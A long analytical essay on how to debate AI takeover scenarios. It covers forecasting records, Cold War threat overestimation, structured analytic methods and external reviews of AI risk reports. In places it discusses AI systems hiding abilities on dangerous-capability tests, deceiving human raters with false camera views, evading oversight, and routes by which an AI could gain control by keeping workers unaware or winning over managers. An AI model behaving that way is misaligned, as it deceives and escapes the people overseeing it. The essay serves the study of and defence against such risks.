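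Grace herself thought that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. Her view, like Carlsmith's estimate, is moderate enough that an argument about obstacles could change someone's mind in either direction.

### Obstacles that need a date

Among obstacle arguments, claims about what AI systems cannot do are the easiest to check and go out of date fastest. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, written in 2025, rested part of its sceptical case on the models of the time. It said that models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and that OpenAI's newest one, GPT-4.5, was only a modest advance and made up answers about 37% of the time. These points were reasonable, but they described one year's models, so a reader a year later would have had to check them all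 again.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected that they might be the wrong tool for the job. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) revisits that judgment and reports that by August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition, including first. A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its own test. De Neufville thinks he was right about the models of 2025 but wrong about what they would become.

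Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never be *much better* than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays such a large part in deciding them. AI drawing level with trained people does not refute this prediction, but a large and lasting lead would. The obstacle they describe is a limit on how well any human or machine can forecast, so it is closer to a physical obstacle than to one of present ability. De Neufville's 2025 claim sounds similar, but it needed a date because it was about present ability.

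Such obstacles may disappear sooner than most people expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. His own forecasts from March 2025 were too low, although many readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

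Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the best system scored 72.6%. Their one large mistake was on a test of computer security skills, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. This mistake is important because many takeover scenarios involve hacking.

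Despite these results, some of the remaining obstacles of this kind may persist. When many forecasters underestimate the same trend, they have in a sense made a single mistake, and the trend could slow. Mathematics tests also measure something much narrower than the ability to take power. But the record does shift the burden of proof onto people who rely on a present limitation. They should say when they last checked it and how long they expect it to last.

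*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes forecasts in five areas, including mathematics, logistics and video games. For each area, it names one task that AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The author scored all ten forecasts in August. If such forecasts are well calibrated, AI systems should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of the year. A sceptic could make similar forecasts about obstacles to takeover, by naming a task that an AI system would have to perform and giving the probability that it will still be unable to do so in a year.

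People can still cite the limits of current systems as obstacles to takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

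Planning is the easiest of these to put a date on. In his 2025 essay, Buterin noted that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete alone was doubling about every seven months, and that at that rate they could work independently for the length of a human career by the mid-2030s. Going from two hours to a working life takes about fifteen doublings, which is almost nine years at seven months each but only five years at four months each. A modest error in the rate therefore moves the date by years.

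The others are harder to date because no single measurement captures them. In the security tests of 2026, several companies' models reached real outside systems, so it is no longer safe to claim that AI cannot get into real-world systems. The tests do not show that a model could stay there after people noticed it and tried to remove it.

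## When does taking an adversary seriously become overestimating it?

An adversary specification can also overestimate the opponent. As Herley observed of security claims, no event exposes this mistake, so it is hard to catch. The Cold War is a partial exception because, after the Soviet Union collapsed, historians could compare American analysts' beliefs about it with Soviet records.

### Team B

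In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was fitting its long-range missiles with several warheads each. Some members of the board that advised the US president on intelligence thought the official estimates of Soviet strength were complacent. They wanted outsiders to study the same secret data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the CIA director, had called for an "automatic challenge" after the 1973 war, but he rejected this proposal. His successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

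The outsiders, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, became known as Team B. Their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team had at most twelve weeks to find out whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. It studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve but did not assess their chances of achieving it.

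Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, who had once worked on such estimates, compared these claims with the later record.

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
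|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | There were 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviet Union might convert medium-range SS-20s into intercontinental missiles | It converted none |
| Finding submarines | It might already have a new kind of detection system | The threat to American missile submarines never arose |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy would not restrain it | Soviet leaders had just cut its growth and did not speed it up again for nine years |
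| Intentions | Direct military challenges to the West were possible within ten years | Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament |

Garthoff found that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its mistaken corrections always made the threat look bigger. If the team had made these errors by chance, some should have made the threat look smaller.

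Soviet warheads had to be accurate to destroy American missiles in their concrete silos. US intelligence had thought that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 470 metres of their targets. After Team B's challenge, the official figure fell to about 400 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used a Soviet official's papers to show that the real distance was about 650 to 700 metres. The first estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision increased the error.

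US intelligence overestimated the next generation of Soviet missiles too. In 1981 it thought a Soviet attack could destroy 75–80% of America's main land-based missiles. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union barely reached that ability in 1991. Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to Soviet missile tests that seemed to go better than American analysts had expected, so Team B does not deserve all the blame.

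### The case for Team B

In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) defended the exercise. He argued that American scientists treated mutual assured destruction almost as a law of nature. Under this doctrine, neither side can attack because the other would destroy it in return. In his view, the scientists assumed that Soviet leaders must accept the doctrine too, while Soviet military journals were discussing how to win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of the team's report and argues that mirror-imaging still harms American assessments.

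Team B's defenders are partly right. In 1964 the official estimators did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the number of American missiles, but by 1969 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The CIA's review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the team's criticism and agreed that the agencies made too little effort to understand Soviet motives. But it found that the team lacked documentation, and it called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic".

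Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War showed that the United States had overestimated the Soviet threat in some ways and underestimated it in others. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet leaders had accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces had a role in deterrence. The History News Network reports that the same study criticised American analysts for exaggerating Soviet aggression, but also for playing down the chance that the Soviet Union would strike first if it expected an attack.

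Team B was right that Soviet leaders might not think like Americans, but it did not know how they did think, and it tended to assume the most threatening possibility. It also did some mirror-imaging itself. The United States planned to refuel its FB-111 bomber in the air and send it against the Soviet Union, so Team B argued that the Backfire could play a similar role against America. The team acknowledged evidence against this, including a shortage of Soviet tanker aircraft and very little refuelling practice. The Soviet Union ultimately used the Backfire for targets nearer home.

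### When finding nothing looks like a warning

The United States kept many of its nuclear missiles in submarines because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The official estimate was that this would remain true for another ten years. Soviet scientists were working hard on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, for example by their magnetic effects or the disturbance they left in the water, but US intelligence had seen no sign of a working system. Team B found the absence of one "difficult to understand", given how much the Soviet Union had spent, and suggested that it might have deployed one already.

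A simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. Suppose analysts start by giving a 20% chance that a secret system exists, and would have a 60% chance of seeing signs of it if it did. Suppose also that they never see such signs when there is no system. If they see nothing, the probability falls to

0.2 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 9%.

Before they look, they have a 12% chance of seeing signs, which would raise the probability to 100%, and an 88% chance of seeing nothing, which would lower it to 9%. The weighted average of these two results must equal the starting probability of 20%. So if seeing a system would raise the probability, seeing nothing has to lower it. If the Soviet Union could hide a system perfectly, seeing nothing would leave the probability at 20% rather than raise it.

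An adversary's silence is a warning only if we would expect to see more activity if nothing were being hidden. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that the work had become secret, since ordinary research would have kept producing papers. But the absence of a visible system for finding submarines doesn't suggest that a secret one exists, because a failed attempt to build one would also leave nothing to see.

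Team B also made the more modest and reasonable claim that the chance of a Soviet breakthrough was not zero and that the official forecast was too confident. The Soviet navy did develop a device for detecting a submarine's wake, according to IBTimes UK, and Western intelligence doubted in a 1970s report that such methods would work at long range. But following a wake is much easier than finding a fleet hidden in an ocean.

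American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq had hidden weapons work before. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that its nuclear programme was further advanced than analysts had thought. When analysts later saw little direct evidence of weapons, they tended to attribute this to skilful concealment. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

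Analysts who discover they were wrong about an adversary can then make the opposite error. In the late 1950s, American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were too high, and politicians warned of a "missile gap" until satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. In the 1960s, the forecasts were too low. Garthoff thinks this second mistake contributed to the alarm about the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

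The same problem arises when an AI model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A pessimist may suspect that it is hiding what it can do. That possibility makes its failure weak evidence of safety, but the failure is not evidence of danger unless a harmless model would have done better. This might be true if the model did well on almost identical tasks that looked innocent.

### The attacks that never happened

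When an obstacle deters an attacker, there is usually no event to write about. People write histories of Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war because the obstacles failed, so anyone who reads about these attacks may conclude too readily that obstacles seldom stop attackers.

Suppose 100 governments consider an attack and face the same obstacle. Eighty give up, fifteen try and fail, and five succeed. If historians write about every success and a third of the failures, a reader will find ten attacks, half of them successful. But only a quarter of all the attempts succeeded, and only 5% of the governments that considered attacking did so successfully.

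Captured records occasionally show that obstacles stopped an attack. In 1940 Germany, which had just conquered France, planned to invade Britain and looked for ways to cross the Channel despite the Royal Navy. It gathered river barges to carry the troops and tried to win control of the air. But the British air force held out, and Hitler postponed the invasion indefinitely. Germany was capable and determined, but it did not find a workaround that it trusted.

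Selection can mislead in the other direction too, because most successful computer intrusions never become public. Famous false alarms such as Team B and the Iraq estimate are also a selected group, well known because they were wrong. To get a fairer sample, researchers could take an old list of obstacles and find out what happened to each one. At least one obstacle in the official estimates of the 1970s held, which was that the Soviet navy would not be able to find American missile submarines within ten years.

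### Does the better player always win?

Some people who expect AI to win a conflict with humans decline to describe how. They compare the conflict to a chess game between a champion and an amateur. A spectator can be confident that the champion will win without foreseeing the moves, and a spectator who could foresee them all would be as good at chess as the champion. Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters cleverer than oneself.

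The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a takeover is impossible unless somebody can describe it in advance. But it assumes that skill decides the game, that the stronger player has enough pieces to win, and that the weaker player does not improve or get help.

A more skilled player can't always win. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies can force a draw against any opponent. Computer scientists proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides also leads to a draw in draughts (checkers). The world as a whole is not like this, because nobody has a list of all the possible moves, and a clever opponent might distract the other player or change the rules. But defenders can make parts of it more like noughts and crosses, for example by letting an AI system choose only from a short list of actions they have already checked.

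Chess shows why material matters. Even the best possible player can at best draw with only a king, because a lone king cannot checkmate. The effect of smaller handicaps is harder to judge from material alone. Enthusiasts have trained chess programs to play without a queen, and these programs still beat many strong amateurs, particularly in fast games, by setting traps and avoiding simple positions.

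The formula behind chess ratings offers a way to think about this. If S is the stronger player's advantage in rating points and H is the size of the handicap in the same units, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S − H)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an advantage of 1,000 points and no handicap, the expected score is 99.7%. A handicap worth 1,200 points cuts it to 24%. If the weaker player then improves by 300 points, it falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the value of a real handicap depends on who is playing and how much time they have. Still, the formula makes it clear that a large advantage in skill settles nothing until somebody compares it with the handicap.

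Both sceptics and pessimists about AI takeover need to weigh the AI's skill against its initial handicap, but nobody has measured either. An AI system might begin with no money, territory or legal rights. This is a large handicap, though unlike a chess player who starts with fewer pieces, the AI could gain resources over time.

Weaker players can also learn. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a weakness that another program had found by playing against the Go program repeatedly. Defenders could similarly practise against copies of an AI system before relying on it. They could also use AI systems of their own, as Buterin argued in his criticism of *AI 2027*, if they could trust those systems. But defenders facing a real takeover attempt might have only one chance, whereas Pelrine could lose as many practice games as he liked.

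### What intelligence cannot do by itself

Some limits apply to any adversary, however intelligent, most obviously the need for energy. Better designs can make a computer more efficient, but it will still need power.

Experiments also take time. Theory and simulation can replace some of them, but an AI system could be wrong about which ones it can safely skip.

In a *chaotic* system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow rapidly. If errors double every D days, a forecast remains useful for about

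T = D × log₂(L/e) days,

where e is the error at the start and L is the largest error that the forecaster can accept. With D at two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small disturbances grow faster. Politics and markets do not follow this formula, but chance events can upset long plans there too.

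Secrecy also limits what a capable adversary can work out. No amount of reasoning reveals a number that somebody chose at random and never wrote down. Similarly, an AI system might be unable to tell whether people are secretly watching it, or whether an apparent opportunity is a test, and it would then have to choose a plan without knowing.

The usual reply is that a capable adversary would choose a route that avoids these limits. It could persuade people to keep supplying electricity, use existing technology, react to events instead of predicting them, and get a secret from someone who knows it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats one of these limits as a complete defence, and an analyst should always check for such routes.

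But avoiding one limit can mean running into another. A plan that relies on existing technology needs no long experiments, but it may need thousands of human helpers, any of whom could give it away. A plan with few helpers would be easier to hide, but it might need robots that nobody has built yet. So even if every limit can be avoided by some route, there may be no single route that avoids them all. To argue that there is one, a pessimist has to describe it and check it against all the limits at once.

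### What a fair specification looks like

A fair adversary specification states what the adversary cannot do as well as what it can. "Smarter than any human" is too vague because it leaves open whether the system can run a factory, how many copies of it exist and how long it has to prepare. Team B's specification lacked an important part because it described Soviet aims without assessing whether the Soviet Union could achieve them. Planners may sensibly prepare for a stronger opponent than they expect, as engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load. They should say how large a safety margin they have added, so that nobody mistakes the result for their best estimate.

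The specification should also hold attacker and defender to the same standard. Team B and others described the growth of Soviet nuclear forces as unprecedented. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but according to the CIA review, the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. In a takeover scenario, if the AI's plans work the first time while every human plan suffers delays, the author should explain why. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a good reason when he argued that defenders would have no AI system they could trust, and his critics could then dispute that reason directly. Sceptics should likewise check whether they have allowed the defenders to cooperate perfectly while the AI makes careless mistakes.

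Finally, anyone who holds the estimate should be able to name an observation that would lower it. Team B treated Soviet caution as a sign that Moscow was waiting until it was stronger, so restraint confirmed the team's view just as aggression would have. People can make the same argument about an AI system that behaves well, and they may be right, but then they need evidence other than its good behaviour to settle the question. For example, a pessimist who expects AI systems to direct large human workforces could agree to lower the estimate if companies spent two years trying to use AI managers and kept having to replace them with people.

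Putting a date on a predicted threat also helps, because events can then contradict the prediction. Team B deserves credit for doing this when it said that a short-term Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. By 1984, anyone who had relied on that forecast had a reason to reconsider the rest of the report.

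## Which structured methods would make debates about AI threat scenarios more reliable?

Sceptics and pessimists who agree on a fair specification can still search carelessly or stop too soon. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this with *structured analytic techniques*, which are written, step-by-step procedures for exposing assumptions and alternatives. People who study AI risk have also developed their own methods. Researchers have tested only some of these methods, with mixed results.

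### What the tests found

American intelligence agencies have seldom tested these techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a study for RAND, found that the few earlier experiments had mixed results. In one study, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

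Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of the agencies' papers. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. This is mildly encouraging, but analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful in other ways, and considering more outcomes doesn't make the conclusion right.

Researchers disagree most about analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts using this method list all the plausible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that reviewed a large random sample of studies, found moderate to strong evidence for this method, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. By 2023, the research still gave some support to brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but not to analysis of competing hypotheses.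 Some cognitive scientists see no evidence that any structured technique reduces bias, and think that some may add new biases.

The dissertation found that people were less creative when they worked face to face, so participants in debates about AI should write their first lists alone. Conflict also tended to improve analysis, which is a reason to include people who really disagree. The dissertation also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. Wason's number experiment seems to suggest the opposite, but the answers its participants received were always correct. An intelligence report may be false, and an analyst who gives it too much weight could reject a true hypothesis.

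Structured techniques also help only if analysts use them, and one in three of the 80 analysts surveyed for the dissertation said they never did. Many analysts told RAND that the techniques took too long, but the dissertation's survey found no significant link between time pressure and use. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had been trained to and thought they were valuable.

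### The premortem

In a *premortem*, a group assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. *The premortem* summarises the instructions that the psychologist Gary Klein gave in 2007. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then writes down possible reasons alone, including any they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all. The leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

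In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein cited this as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons *correctly*, but the researchers had not measured whether the reasons were good.

In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, each using one of five approaches. The premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. After students suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most among those who had done the premortem.

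Gallop and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2016 with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. They randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target instead of on contact. A panel of experts then judged the results without knowing which method each team had used.

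The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project that had run into unexpected trouble, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying what had gone wrong. That result is the most relevant for anyone looking for workarounds, because the panel could check the teams' answers against what had happened. Gallop's thesis on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem did better than brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

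Results since then have been weaker. *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) reports three experiments. In the first, 52 army cadets completed timed field exercises in teams and committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method. In the second, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, and those who used a premortem gave no more reasons for failure than those who imagined the worst case. In the third, which had 82 participants, those who used a premortem did give more reasons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence more than an unrelated task did, but that doing it in a group made no measurable difference. The group experiment had only 43 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

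*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest set of premortem studies. Across four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again made people less confident, but they tended to blame their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as bad luck, and they did no more than other participants to improve their results.

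Premortems therefore seem to lower confidence, which helps only people who started out overconfident. In a debate about takeover, both sides should do one. The sceptic would assume that an AI system has taken power despite the obstacle, and the pessimist would assume that it tried and people stopped it. Each should name a mistake that somebody could have corrected. An answer such as "nobody checked whether the workers would notice" gives the group something to investigate, while "the AI was too clever" and "we got lucky" explain nothing.

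### Proposing a plan and breaking it

Some AI safety researchers look for flaws in a similar way but repeat the search many times. In *My research methodology*, written in about 2021, Paul Christiano describes how he alternates between thinking of a method for training an AI system that would not deceive people or resist correction and trying to think of a plausible story in which the method fails. If he finds one, he rejects or changes the method.

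Christiano's first example is a system that predicts what its cameras would show after each action it could take. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos they would like. In his failure story, the system understands the world better than the people do, so it finds an action that makes the cameras show something pleasant but false.

One proposed fix is to give people AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Christiano answered that the system might have learned about events outside the cameras' view through a process too complicated for the assistants to repeat, so the assistants could not tell anyone that the picture was false. Another proposed fix is to look for a description of the world that people can understand and that predicts the videos equally well. He imagined this failing because the system might describe everything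 in terms of atoms, and people could not find the things they care about in that description.

He then noticed a mistake in his own story. A computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the same computer. This did not remove the threat for long, because the system could still use a less extreme description that people would find alien. But the mistake shows why the person breaking a plan should also add detail to their story and check it. A vague account of how an AI system gets past an obstacle may turn out to be impossible once somebody tries to write out the steps.

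Christiano also avoids the amateur cryptographer's mistake of repairing one flaw at a time. When he can't think of a story in which a whole family of methods would fail, he keeps looking. When several methods fail, he looks for a common reason.

His standard is deliberately strict, since a single plausible failure rules out a method even if that failure would probably never happen. This suits someone designing a safe system, but it does not show how likely failure is. Critics objected that any method must fail under some conditions, and that his stories involve unrealistically simple AI systems. He replied that a method which fails for simple systems will probably fail for complicated ones too. He put the chance of finding a method he could not break at 25–50%, and thought that even then the evidence for it would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it.

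Someone who argues both sides of a takeover debate will miss the same things each time, so different people should argue each side and take turns. The sceptic proposes an obstacle, the pessimist describes a workaround, the sceptic adds a countermeasure, and so on. They should keep a written record, because it is easy to forget that a countermeasure introduced in the third round depends on something the sceptic gave up in the first.

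### Writing a rival scenario

Support theory suggests that a detailed takeover scenario has an unfair advantage over a short list of objections. One remedy is to ask the critic to write a rival scenario in which people keep control, with the same starting date and adversary specification and about the same length. The two writers then look for the first event on which they disagree.

This exercise would have helped Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo in their argument about *AI 2027*. To turn his proposed defences into a scenario, Buterin would have had to say who built them, which AI systems helped, and why the leading AI did not interfere. Kokotajlo would have had to explain, at the same point in his story, how the AI systems sabotaged the work without anyone noticing. Writing two parallel stories might have brought them sooner to the question they ended on, which was whether people would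 have an AI system they could trust.

Nobody appears to have tested the use of rival scenarios in debates about AI, and Tetlock's results are a reason for caution. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to outline several possible futures, not to make predictions. Debates about AI should use them the same way. Two scenarios can show where people disagree, but readers should not treat them as the only possibilities or ask which one feels more likely.

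### An experiment with people who disagreed

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out what would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were experts in relevant fields who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical.

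They read background material, argued online and by video, and made forecasts for eight weeks. They also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Most of these were about whether particular events would happen by 2030.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
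| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely converged, and many participants said that the arguments had not caused the changes they did make. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason, because the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

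The sceptics mostly wanted to see real demonstrations of danger. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The groups expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. A small effect is unsurprising, because if people expected one question to settle most of their dispute, they would already disagree less.

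The project did show which disagreements mattered. Both groups thought AI would probably be able to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced system. Some sceptics also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

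The result is a poor guide to how most people would behave, because the organisers chose participants who strongly disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped recruit the worried group. Another reader argued that if an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably weak. Those records deserve some weight, but more recent evidence does not favour the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a larger 2022 exercise with 169 participants. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

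Forecasting 2025 correctly also doesn't show that someone can forecast 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will use questions that resolve by 2030 to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

### Published arguments and outside reviewers

Some AI companies now publish arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that the company has not overlooked an important route. Everyone who relies on a list of obstacles assumes this, but few people write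 it down. Stating the assumption lets critics challenge it by naming a route the company missed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited abilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

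They therefore accepted the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the most important finding, that the reassurance depends on limits to the current model's abilities. It could disappear with the next model, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Such a veto is still a problem because readers would never see a review that a company had blocked.

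METR has also examined Anthropic's claims about AI doing research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR had much more access for its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

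Giving outside assessors more access does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but METR also says that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation without being able to examine that evidence themselves.

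Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was giving her own opinion, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims move towards this, but the word "sufficient" in them is still too vague to check unless the company says what would count as a serious omission.

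### A combined procedure

People could combine the best parts of these methods into an exercise for a small group of sceptics and pessimists. Nobody has tested the whole exercise, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | What people do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on an adversary specification and on what counts as a takeover | Proposal, based on the way security proofs state their assumptions |
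| 2 | Write lists of obstacles alone, then combine them | Evidence that people are less creative face to face |
| 3 | Spend equal, recorded time on workarounds and on countermeasures | Some evidence that premortems help people find problems; the equal time is a proposal |
| 4 | Ask outsiders to judge both | Companies and researchers already use outside judges, but nobody has shown that they make takeover estimates more accurate |
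| 5 | Restate the probabilities | Evidence that wording affects them; the remedy is a proposal |
| 6 | Name observations that would change them, with dates | The Forecasting Research Institute tried this and found useful questions but little convergence |

The third step does the most to prevent either side from stopping once it finds an answer it likes. The group should fix the time in advance and use all of it, even if someone finds an excellent workaround early. Everyone should work on both tasks. If the pessimists look only for workarounds and the sceptics only for countermeasures, neither side has to try to prove itself wrong. A record of hours also helps readers judge how thoroughly each side searched. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the worried group.

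The outside judges should know about the obstacle but not who proposed each idea, and they should have no stake in the answer. They decide whether each workaround would succeed under the specification and, if not, name the step that would fail. They judge countermeasures the same way and merge ideas that differ only in wording.

Participants should write down their final probabilities privately. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people attend closely to what their allies think.

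A group could do all this in two or three days. It could realistically aim to find out which assumption divides its members and what evidence would bear on it, but it should not expect to reach agreement, since eight weeks were not enough for that in 2023.

### An example: the AI needs people to keep it running

Suppose a sceptic says that an AI system could not take power because it depends on people to run power stations and maintain hardware. The group first agrees on a specification of the AI and its situation. The AI can do any job that a skilled person could do from a computer. It runs as many copies of itself as a large company has employees, and it has as much money as that company. It wants lasting control over governments and the economy, and has ten years to gain it. During that time it needs human workers to keep its electricity and hardware going, and it can't be sure which of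 its messages people are reading.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how long AI will need human workers. The group can run the exercise without settling this by accepting an assumption about it, then repeat the exercise without that assumption.

Next, the group writes out the conditions the obstacle depends on, which the sceptic left unstated. The AI does need workers, but this stops a takeover only if people realise in time what is happening, enough of them then withdraw their labour or cut the AI off, and they can hold out for longer than the AI can.

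Everyone then spends two hours on workarounds and two on countermeasures. They might produce a list like this one.

| Workaround | Countermeasure | Question for the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Keep workers in their usual jobs at their usual pay | Make sure workers can find out who controls the company, and agree in advance when they should stop | Would enough of them stop if they knew? |
| Win the support of people who already manage the workers | Require several independent people to approve important decisions | Could the AI win over enough of them? |
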